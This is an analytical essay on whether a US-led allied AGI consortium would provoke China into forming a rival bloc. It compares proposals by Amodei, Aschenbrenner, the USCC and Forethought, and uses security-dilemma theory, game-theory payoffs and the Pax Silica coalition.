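# Whether an allied AGI consortium would provoke a rival Chinese-led bloc

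## What an allied AGI consortium is, and what would count as a rival bloc

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it. Since 2024 several writers have argued that the United States should pursue it with other democracies and without China. An allied AGI consortium, in the strict sense, is a joint project of the United States and partner democracies to build AGI without China. By early December 2026 no government had announced one.

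Critics of an allied AGI consortium expect Beijing to see it as containment, a policy meant to stop a rival's power from growing, beyond just guarding particular technologies. They expect China to respond by forming its own coalition, and the race to speed up. How plausible this is depends a good deal on the proposal, because proposals differ in who belongs, what the members share, and even whether there are any members besides the United States.

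### Four proposals

The best-known name for the idea, "entente", comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He called for a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that sided with it. Amodei hoped that even the adversaries would eventually find that bargain better than competing. He did not list members or propose a joint laboratory. The democracies would mostly pool policy, above all control over chips. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, also uses the word "entente", while others privately prefer "hegemony" or "crush China". He considers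 the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he wanted an inner circle of allies in it, including Britain and the Asian democracies that make chips. The partners would share talent, industry and the supply chain, with China as the adversary. His precedent was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the series' predictions in May 2026 and found no merger of the AI laboratories, no trillions of dollars from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies. US export controls had also become looser. He calls that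 verdict provisional, since some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 or later.

The proposal with the most official standing is also the one that people most easily mistake for an allied project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is an advisory body that Congress created in 2000. All twelve commissioners approved the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), and their first recommendation was that Congress should set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" with the aim of winning a race to AGI. They defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". They asked for two specific measures:

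- multiyear contracting authority, with funding, so that the executive branch could pay leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies to pursue the goal;
- a "DX rating" for items that the AI industry needs, which is the highest priority grade for American defence orders.

The recommendation for a national AGI programme doesn't mention allies. The omission was probably deliberate, since the commissioners had partners in mind for other purposes. In the full list of proposals, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Recommendations*, they wrote that the government should act "unilaterally or with key international partners" on quantum technology. Elsewhere in the report, they called for a US-led coalition to align trade and investment policy. Chinese state media covered the report within days, and Xu and Yang (2024), in *US report on China slammed*, cited experts who thought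 it made Washington look weak.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out a detailed multinational design. It is labelled work in progress, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The design is modelled on Intelsat, the body through which governments jointly owned a worldwide satellite network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025) had already proposed Intelsat as an alternative to the usual comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, arguing that people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce.

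The project would have nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence with one another (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, matter to the production of advanced chips. Votes follow equity:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
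| Reserve for all countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| For sale to later members and companies (companies get no votes) | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the system or when to release it, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these but would need the support of at least five other founders to pass one.

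Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding state could shut them down with a kill switch. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the finished model and split it into parts, which the founders could reassemble only if two-thirds of them agreed. One or more companies would do the development under contract. Members would promise not to train any model using more than 10^27 floating-point operations (the individual arithmetic steps of a training run) without the project's approval.

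Forethought leaves China off the list of founders because it presumes Washington would refuse to include it, but proposes inviting it to join later, and leaves Taiwan off too to make that likelier. A country that stays outside but stops training frontier models would still receive a share of the profits, access to the project's models and a promise that members will not use AI against its sovereignty. A country that keeps training them would lose all AI-related trade, and Forethought mentions China and Russia as places to which suppliers might have to stop selling. China would therefore have to join a project with a built-in American majority, give up its own frontier models, or face an embargo. The invitation may well be sincere, but Beijing could easily take it for an ultimatum. Forethought itself concedes that a coalition of democracies is less likely than a UN-led project to include China,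 "which could lead to racing or conflict".

The companion note *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that if AI starts to improve itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government, and that a coalition of democracies would then be a safer owner than one state or one company. Chinese officials who found this argument convincing would have good reason to worry about a project they did not control.

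Only Aschenbrenner and Forethought propose consortia in the strict sense, and Forethought's could include China. Amodei describes a strategy for a group of countries, while the commission describes a programme for one country.

### Pax Silica, the nearest existing thing

People in this debate tend to conflate three kinds of arrangement. In a joint AGI project, governments build a system and own it in common. In a supply-chain coalition, they protect the inputs (minerals, chips, energy, data centres) and leave companies to build the AI systems. A governance body writes rules or standards and may own nothing. China has reason to fear that a joint project would give others a decisive weapon, that a supply-chain coalition would leave it short of parts, and that a governance body would hold it to rules others wrote. Its reaction to one arrangement is therefore weak evidence of how it would react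 to another.

Pax Silica is a supply-chain coalition that the United States launched in December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed the founding declaration with representatives of Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel, according to the American state broadcaster VOA (2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, also lists Britain among the first signatories. Helberg was one of the twelve commissioners who endorsed the Manhattan Project proposal in 2024.

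In the Pax Silica declaration (hosted on the Government of Lithuania's website), the signatories speak of reducing "excessive dependencies" and of a trusted ecosystem of AI developers and vendors. The State Department said at the launch that it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could use it as leverage, and that it did not mean to isolate any one country. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026), writing about India's entry, notes that some observers call Pax Silica a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

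The coalition grew quickly. Nine new parties joined around a summit in Washington in June 2026 (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026), and the European Union joined on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). ITIF counted 25 signatories by August, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported 26 by late November.

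On 15 November 2026 ten of them signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints in full with the State Department's note. The signatories are the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They set out a common understanding of the sensitive technology and critical infrastructure they want to protect. Sensitive technology includes the knowledge and components behind it, and its theft or illicit transfer would give "hostile actors" a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure ranges from ports and power supply to the digital platforms that run them. The signatories also resolved to form working groups, and the State Department lists five proposed ones, on topics such as policy frameworks, AI adoption and supply-chain security.

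Some of the language sounds like an alliance, such as the signatories' affirmation that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", but that sentence imposes no duty. The text contains no budget, shared computing power, joint model or penalty for a member that does nothing, and it never names China. It also uses the term "super intelligence", which has been the Trump administration's name for AI in general since September 2026. A footnote explains that for some participants the term simply refers to artificial intelligence.

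Pax Silica's membership also doesn't fit the usual picture of democracies against autocracies, which a writer in Current Affairs criticizes in Amodei's thinking. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies. Five of the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal signed the agreement in San Francisco. Two more, Germany and the Netherlands, were due to sign the following week, according to *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026). So Pax Silica could supply much of a consortium's membership, but so far it pools almost nothing that a consortium would need.

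### A scale for China's response

The phrase "forming a rival bloc" is too broad to be useful, so it helps to sort the possible Chinese responses into five levels. The examples for the top two levels are hypothetical.

| Rung | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protest | The day after the San Francisco signing, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposes closed, exclusive groupings in AI, as VOA reported |
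| 2 | Faster national effort | Larger state subsidies for chips and AI, on top of those that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission described in 2024 |
| 3 | A governance organization | The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which began in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members, by the count of The Standard |
| 4 | A technology-sharing coalition with obligations | A treaty under which China supplies chips and models to states that promise not to buy American ones |
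| 5 | A joint AGI project | China, Russia and other partners train a single frontier model with pooled computers and staff |

A rival bloc here means a China-led group of states with shared AI resources or obligations, which starts at rung 4 of the scale. An editorial in The Standard already calls Pax Silica and WAICO "rival blocs" and compares them to NATO and the Warsaw Pact, though it also notes that Pax Silica is non-binding. On this scale the comparison is premature for both groups, because WAICO does not reach rung 4 and Pax Silica would not reach it either if China had founded it.

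The rungs rank responses by how closely they resemble a bloc, not by how dangerous they are. A large, secret speed-up of China's own programme is on rung 2, but it could do more harm than many new organisations on rung 3. China can also respond on several rungs at once.

### What it means to provoke

A consortium provokes China if it causes Beijing to take a step that Beijing would not otherwise have taken, or to take it sooner or on a larger scale. A Chinese step does not count merely because it came after the consortium. For example, China proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed, so Pax Silica cannot have caused the proposal, even though WAICO looks like a reply to it. Pax Silica may have sped up WAICO's founding or made Beijing recruit harder, but showing that would require evidence of what China had planned anyway.

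The test also needs a stated alternative, and much of the debate is careless about this. Forethought compares its project with a US-only government programme, private companies under regulation, and a UN-led project. If Washington would otherwise follow the commission's advice, China would face a state-backed American race either way, and the consortium would be responsible only for what the allies add, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, extra money, and the sight of nine governments acting together. Compared with private companies under regulation, the same consortium would be a far bigger change and could bear far more of the blame.

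There are roughly three views on how China would respond to a consortium. Some people think it would provoke China, because Chinese leaders would see proof that the democracies mean to shut them out of the most important technology of the century, and would spend more and look for partners. Others think it would deter China, because a coalition with most of the chips and a long lead could make racing look hopeless and a deal attractive, as Amodei hopes. A third group thinks it would change little, because Beijing has long assumed the worst about American intentions and is already moving as fast as it can.

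These disagreements are about facts as much as theory. The camps disagree about what Chinese leaders already believe. If those leaders are certain that Washington wants to contain them, a consortium would not change their view. The camps also disagree about how much spare capacity China has, since a country that is short of chips cannot race much harder however angry it gets, while one that has held money or computing power in reserve can. A bloc also needs members, and the camps disagree about whether governments that now buy from both sides would accept obligations to one of them. Finally, they interpret the historical record differently, including China's reactions to earlier Western clubs and the Soviet Union's reaction to the Western institutions of the late 1940s.

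## The case that a consortium would provoke China

People who expect an allied AGI consortium to provoke China usually reason in four steps:

1. Beijing cannot verify that the members have peaceful intentions, now or later.
2. AGI might give its owners a decisive advantage over everyone else.
3. By leaving China out, the members show that they mean to use this advantage against it.
4. China therefore speeds up its own programme and looks for partners.

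The argument rests on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, even if neither wants to attack. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950. He argued that groups with no authority above them gather power to escape the power of others, which makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst in turn. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, set out the spiral model in a 1976 book. In this model, pressure on a fearful but non-aggressive state produces counter-pressure and mutual escalation. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) explains that the security dilemma makes such a spiral rational, since states that want only safety may still have to compete for it.

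In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies, so Germany was exposed whatever Britain intended. A consortium might put China in the same position, because an AGI that could protect the members' networks could probably also break into Chinese ones.

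This argument assumes that Beijing mainly wants security. In the competing deterrence model, firmness restrains an ambitious state and concessions encourage it. Jervis himself warned that people alert to the security dilemma can mistake an aggressor for a frightened state, as he thought the British did with Hitler.

### Beijing cannot verify peaceful intent

A consortium could promise not to use AI against outsiders, as the consortium Forethought proposes would. But leaders cannot bind their successors, as Jervis points out, and even perfect inspections cannot guarantee what a state will want later. Beijing would have to trust the promise through several changes of government in Washington, while the consortium's AI kept improving.

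Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state can reassure others by revealing its motives without endangering itself only when offensive and defensive capabilities are distinct and the balance between them is neutral. AGI probably fails the first condition, because the same model could design a vaccine, run a supply chain or plan an attack.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful in *The Manhattan Trap*. They expect that building superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would require enormous data centres that other states could easily observe. Auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could cover some of what observation misses. The checks wouldn't have to be perfect, because a state that fears the race has little reason to cheat.

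This may well be right, but it concerns a promise not to build, and a consortium would be building openly. Foreign inspectors could count its chips without learning what its members planned to do with the finished system.

### AGI might give its owners a decisive advantage

How much that uncertainty matters depends on what Beijing stands to lose. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait for clearer evidence, while a more fragile one has to act on the first ambiguous sign. He cites the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would mean almost certain catastrophe. Chinese planners would probably have much the same argument about a consortium.

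Jervis also asks two things about the weapons themselves. Does offence or defence have the advantage? Offence has it if destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. And can observers tell an offensive posture from a defensive one? The answers give four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Postures look alike | Doubly dangerous | Security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
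| Postures look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

AGI belongs in the top row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive postures are hard to tell apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look almost identical and both sectors depend on it. Even a purely protective use could be threatening. Nuclear deterrence works because each side's cities are exposed to the other's missiles, so by Jervis's logic a state that could shield its population would gain the power to change the status quo. If AGI gave the United States a reliable missile shield, the shield would protect Americans but also take away China's deterrent.

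Whether AGI favours offence is much less certain. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owners complete dominance. James Fearon, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could undo nuclear deterrence. A country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, randomise its plans, use decoys, or deliver weapons by some means other than missiles. Nobody could test a disarming first strike in advance, and it would succeed only if an enormous number of things went right at once. If Fearon is right, AGI belongs in the top right of the table, where both sides can be reasonably safe.

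Katzke and Futerman similarly concede that with AGI, as opposed to superintelligence, a state might gain more by spreading the technology through its economy than by building it first, and that its rivals could keep up if progress were gradual.

The provocation argument can hold despite these objections, since it requires only that Chinese leaders fear a decisive advantage. Karl Mueller, also in Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability will depend less on how close AGI is or what it can do than on what leaders believe about it. Jervis finds that Europe before 1914 came closest to the doubly dangerous world. Leaders there thought attack had a big advantage until trench warfare showed otherwise. Supporters of an entente make such a belief more likely when they advertise AGI as the key to military superiority. Mueller advises whoever leads the race not to oversell AGI.

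Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, rejects this classification. He argues that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, there is little hope for restraint, but the claim that a consortium would provoke China is also weaker, because China would compete with whatever the United States built.

### Exclusion signals hostile aims

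At the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the treaty. He quoted the Bible on the guilty fleeing when no one pursues. Jervis uses the exchange to show how a failure of empathy feeds a spiral of hostility. A government sure of its own good intentions assumes its rival knows about them too, so it takes the rival's protests as proof of guilt. Members of a consortium could easily treat Chinese objections the same way.

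Excluding China from a consortium would be a stronger signal than excluding it from an American national programme. A national programme would exclude every other country too, so China's exclusion would signal little by itself. A consortium's founders would have sorted the world into countries they trust with AGI and countries they don't. Forethought's proposed embargo would make that division harsher.

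A consortium could even look less threatening than a national programme. Jervis observes that coalitions of rough equals usually defend the status quo, because fear holds them together better than hope of gain does. Mueller suggests in a footnote that a multinational project without China might reassure Beijing if the allies seemed likely to moderate American intentions.

How much a consortium would provoke China depends on who controls its votes. According to Jervis, single dominant nations have waged most of history's major campaigns of expansion, and the United States would hold a majority in Forethought's project. The other founders could block major decisions, which is a real constraint, but Beijing would presumably question how often Australia or Japan would do so.

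### Why fear might lead to racing

Even if the consortium frightened China's leaders, they would still have to decide whether to race. A simple game shows what that decision depends on. China and the consortium each choose between restraint and racing. The ranking of outcomes comes from Jervis's version of the Stag Hunt, also known as an assurance game. The hunters eat best if they trap a stag together, but any of them may leave to chase a rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay. The numbers are illustrative and show only China's payoffs.

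| | Consortium holds back | Consortium races |
|---|---|---|
| China holds back | 4 | 0 |
| China races | 3 | 2 |

If Beijing believes the consortium will hold back with probability p, then on average restraint is worth 4p to China and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must be above 2/3.

Suppose China's p starts at 0.70. Restraint is then worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so China holds back. If the launch of a consortium lowers p to 0.60, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so China races even though its aims haven't changed.

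The consortium changes China's decision only because China's trust started close to the threshold. If it had started at 0.40, China would already have been racing, and if it had started at 0.95, China could have lost the same amount of trust and still held back. A consortium could also change the payoffs. If the allies' chips and money made being left behind worse for China, lowering that payoff from 0 to −2, the threshold would rise to 0.80, and China would race at 0.70 without having lost any trust.

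Now suppose China's payoff from racing alone is 5. If the consortium holds back, China gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraint. If the consortium races, China gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraint. Racing is better for China whatever it expects the consortium to do (this is the prisoner's dilemma), so the consortium's choice doesn't change China's. The provocation argument therefore holds only if Chinese leaders prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

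Katzke and Futerman argue that rational leaders should have that preference. People who want to race for superintelligence assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. The "Manhattan trap" is that the same assumptions make the race dangerous for whoever is winning it. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic, and progress fast enough to produce one would leave little time to work out controls. Even if the controls worked, the few people in charge of the system would have enough power to overthrow their own government.

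Secrecy does not solve the problem, because rivals keep up if their spies can steal the project's work and have more reason to attack if they can't.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and being left behind 0. (Their payoff table matches their text only if the column player's number comes first.) With these numbers, restraint is the better choice for a state that puts the chance of its rival's restraint above one in nine, so a consortium would have to destroy nearly all of Beijing's trust to push it into racing.

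But the paper also gives the example of a state that sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% risk that its rival will build it otherwise, with both outcomes equally bad. That state would build, unless it became more than 90% sure that its rival would hold back. The paper's examples therefore allow for a China that is very hard to provoke or one that is almost impossible to reassure.

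Tegmark makes a blunter case against the entente in his essay *The Hopium Wars*. He calls the contest a suicide race that both sides lose if either builds AGI, because people are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. If the West pursues an entente, he writes, China is virtually guaranteed to do the same, and both will cut corners on safety.

He gives no evidence about China for this, and the argument has a gap. If racing is suicide and Chinese leaders know it, they gain nothing by racing, whatever the West does. They would race only if they thought racing was less dangerous than he does.

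Tegmark's alternative fits his premises better. Each country would develop "tool AI", meaning controllable systems for specific goals, and would hold back AGI until its developers could show quantitatively that it was safe. He expects governments to do this out of self-interest, so neither side would have to trust the other first.

### Partners, or sabotage

The step from a faster Chinese programme to a Chinese-led coalition has the least support, though Jervis does supply a mechanism. When offence has the advantage and states expect short wars, they recruit allies in peacetime because they cannot wait until the fighting starts, and the world tends to split into two camps. If Beijing thought AGI would decide the rivalry quickly, it might want to recruit partners beforehand.

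But that mechanism is about armies, and it's less clear what partners would add to a Chinese AGI project, since several of the countries that matter most for advanced chips would already be in the consortium. Katzke and Futerman expect attacks and espionage, and Tegmark expects a race, but none of them describes a Chinese bloc or says who would join it.

China might not speed up. Mueller thinks it could choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first, collecting what it could through espionage, and then putting the technology to better use.

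China could also respond with sabotage, which isn't on the five-rung scale. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state bidding for a monopoly on advanced AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Mueller lists methods that range from cyberattacks and hidden sabotage to assassination and missile strikes. The covert methods are hard to deter because the attacker may expect to escape blame. Sabotage also requires no partners, so a consortium could severely provoke China without a rival bloc forming.

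Spreading the project across several allied countries would add redundancy and make it harder to disable, which might discourage an attack. But it could also reassure rivals less. Mueller notes that a state can reassure its rivals by leaving itself vulnerable to them, and that it cannot maximise both protection and vulnerability.

### The features that would alarm Beijing most

China's reaction could depend as much on how a consortium is designed as on whether it exists. Secrecy would probably damage trust the most. Jervis observes that weapons and strategies that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and Beijing would be unable to tell whether a hidden project was cautious or rushed. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide a project of this size, so secrecy might alarm China while gaining the members little. Full openness, however, would help Chinese engineers catch up.

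Military control would confirm Beijing's fear that the system has a military purpose. According to Jervis, states are more alarmed by a rival's new transport links when the links have no commercial value, because only a military purpose can explain them. A project run by a defence ministry loses its commercial explanation in the same way. Amodei's strategy offers little commercial explanation even without military control. It relies on "robust military superiority" and hopes for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union broke up. Katzke and Futerman say this language gives China and Russia clear reason to worry.

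Denying China chips would hurt it immediately, whatever the consortium's members later did with AGI, and would take away its ability to wait before responding. Jervis argues that a state with time to mobilise later need not match every move its rival makes. If China expected to lose access to chips next year, it would have good reason to stockpile them and build factories now. Jervis traces Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War partly to the search for secure supplies. Denial would also slow China down, which is its purpose.

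If the members ruled out ever admitting China, they would remove much of its reward for restraint. In the game, China holds back because mutual restraint is worth 4 to it, and part of that value could come from a share in whatever the two sides built later. If the value fell to 3.5, China would have to be 80% sure of the consortium's restraint instead of 67%. Forethought tries to avoid this problem by offering China a later invitation and a share of the profits. This is close to Jervis's advice that a state make cooperation more attractive if it cannot make deadlock the worst outcome for its rival. But the offer's value to China depends on how far it trusts the consortium to keep its word.

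## The case that a consortium would deter China or change little

People who doubt that a consortium would provoke China disagree about why. Some believe outside pressure changes Beijing's behavior and expect the consortium to deter it, while others believe pressure mostly doesn't change that behavior and expect little effect. Evidence for one view therefore often counts against the other.

### Firmness as restraint

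Jervis set out the deterrence model in the same 1976 book as the spiral model. In it, the danger begins when an ambitious state decides that its opponents are weak or irresolute. It tests them, usually over something minor, and if they give way, it expects them to do so again and asks for more. Its opponents therefore have to stand firm even when little is at stake and be careful with friendly gestures, which can look like weakness. Supporters of the deterrence model usually cite the 1930s, while supporters of the spiral model cite 1914. Jervis thought that each model fitted some states, and that a government that applied the wrong one would make matters worse.

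The entente Amodei proposed in 2024 follows the deterrence model, combining the threat of military superiority with the reward of a share in AI's benefits. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes the condition that countries must support "the coalition's strategy to promote democracy" to receive those benefits. As more countries accepted, the worst adversaries would become isolated. This could prevent a rival bloc even if Beijing stayed hostile, because China would have fewer potential partners and has fewer advanced chips with which to make a competing offer.

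Aschenbrenner proposes a different offer in *Situational Awareness*. He would wait until the American-led side was clearly going to win, then offer China a deal its leaders would know was their best option. They would accept limits on building superintelligence in exchange for a share of its peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference in their affairs. The guarantee matters because Amodei's plan includes using AI to defeat censorship in autocracies, so the Communist Party could expect his offer to weaken its rule.

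The most detailed recent case for a lead over China is *2028*, a policy paper that Amodei's company, Anthropic, published in May 2026. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). It argues that talks with China on AI safety would go best if the allies had such a lead, and that a close race would push companies and governments on both sides to neglect safety. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it would profit from these policies.

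In testimony to a House committee, Beall (2025) said that America should out-compete China commercially and militarily. But he thought that nobody could win the superintelligence race, only survive it, and he said that America should stay open to a narrow deal on superintelligence if verification proved possible.

### A course set by China's own aims

The second view starts from how early China set out its AI ambitions. China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national AI plan in July 2017, seven years before Amodei wrote about an entente. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

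Anthropic points out that two parts of China's drive to make its own chips, the Made in China 2025 industrial policy and the state's chip investment fund, began years before American export controls. More recently, Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing has avoided them to develop its own industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The drive continued even when Washington offered to relax the pressure, though China would have done the same if it expected Washington to cut it off again later.

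Chinese companies also adopted the goal of building AGI without an allied consortium to prompt them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told Chinese interviewers in 2023 and 2024 that his goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that AGI was his company's primary objective.

This is good evidence that China would pursue advanced AI whatever its rivals did, but weaker evidence that a consortium would change nothing. The 2017 plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition, and it appeared soon after AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, had beaten the world's best Go players. Foreign achievements were already influencing China's aims. The plan also sets goals for industry and research but does not commit the state to a crash programme for AGI. A consortium might prompt Beijing to start one.

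The United States influences the speed of China's AI development more than its aims. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They keep up by distilling American models, reusing methods that American companies have already proved, and reading published American research. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic similarly puts the American lead at six to nine months, and says it could be around 18 months without distillation. A consortium could therefore slow China down by guarding its work well, or speed it up by racing ahead but leaking, even if Chinese leaders' aims stayed the same.

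### How to tell what China wants

Whether the spiral or the deterrence model applies depends on China's motives, which outsiders have to infer from its behaviour. Glaser distinguishes states that want only security from "greedy" ones that want to expand even when they are safe. Both kinds say they are peaceful, so their statements are little guide to their motives. A costly signal is more informative because it is an act that would require a much greater sacrifice from one kind of state than from the other.

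In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd applies this idea to the Cold War. Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other side, the preference that defines the assurance game. To prove that it has this preference, a state has to make a concession large enough that an exploitative state would refuse to make it, but small enough that the state can survive if it gets nothing back. Mikhail Gorbachev made several such concessions, including a 1988 promise to withdraw troops from Eastern Europe without asking for anything in return.

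The same reasoning suggests what to look for in China's case:

| Chinese act | If China wants security | If China wants dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Admits inspectors to its largest data centres if the other side does too | Likely | Unlikely |
| Slows down when the other side verifiably slows down | Likely | Unlikely, since it could overtake |
| Goes on releasing its best models openly after taking the lead | Possible | Unlikely |
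| Rejects equal limits with good verification | Unlikely | Likely |
| Makes partners give up American technology although nobody threatens its own access | Unlikely | Likely |
| Protests, subsidises chips or founds a governance organisation | Likely | Likely |

Suppose an observer thinks China is equally likely to be seeking security or dominance. Suppose also that a security-seeking China would accept mutual inspections 60% of the time, and a dominance-seeking one 10% of the time (both figures are made up). If China accepts, the observer should put the chance that it wants security at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. If it refuses, the chance falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. But if either kind of China would subsidise its chip industry 95% of the time, seeing the subsidies leaves the estimate at 50%. Most of the evidence people cite about China's AI policy, in either direction,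 is like the subsidies in that it is about as likely under one motive as the other.

China's response to an offer can show whether it is driven by fear or ambition only if the offer is fair. A frightened China would be as likely as an ambitious one to reject a limit that froze the American lead. Inspections are also riskier for the weaker side, because they could reveal targets for sabotage. A consortium that offered China only an embargo or permanent second place would therefore learn almost nothing from a refusal.

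China faces the same problem in assessing the consortium. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants companies to pause AI research soon, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. A pause would satisfy Kydd's first condition, since a coalition bent on dominance would be reluctant to lose the time. Whether it satisfies the second depends on how quickly China could use the pause to catch up.

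### What the consortium would be deterring

Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps an opponent from starting something, such as an attack, from compellence, which makes an opponent stop or reverse course. Compellence is usually harder, because the opponent has to give way in public. Chinese companies are already trying to build AGI, so when supporters of a lead say it would deter China from racing, they are mostly describing compellence, or just hoping that China will become discouraged.

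Ordinary deterrence does apply to sabotage. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists three ways to prevent attacks on an AGI project. The owners can protect it so well that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or make leaving it alone more rewarding than attacking. A consortium with several governments and many sites could protect its project reasonably well. But China could give up sabotage and still train its own models as fast as it can, so we would learn little about the race from a consortium's success in deterring sabotage.

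### Whether a large lead discourages or frightens

How a lead affects the race depends on why China speeds up. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two equal countries that can each run a normal AGI programme or a riskier, accelerated one. It finds that countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk.

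The assumption that the two sides are equal fails if the consortium has a lead, but a rough extension is easy. China's gain from accelerating is the increase in its chance of being first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, first place is worth 100 to China, and the money and risk involved in accelerating reduce its payoff by 6.

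| Situation | Increase in chance of being first | Value of second place | Gain from accelerating | Does China accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consortium | 15 points | 40 | 0.15 × 60 = 9 | Yes |
| Consortium has a large lead | 5 points | 40 | 0.05 × 60 = 3 | No |
| Same lead, and China fears domination | 5 points | −60 | 0.05 × 160 = 8 | Yes |
| Same lead, and China trusts an offer to share benefits | 5 points | 70 | 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 | No |

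The consortium's lead discourages China from racing by making extra effort less useful, but it also frightens China if it makes second place look worse. Abraham and colleagues assume in their model that second place always has some positive value, but a Chinese leader who expected the winner to undermine Communist Party rule would disagree. Without an offer that Beijing believes, a larger lead could either increase racing or reduce it, so incentives for China can't be an afterthought to pressure.

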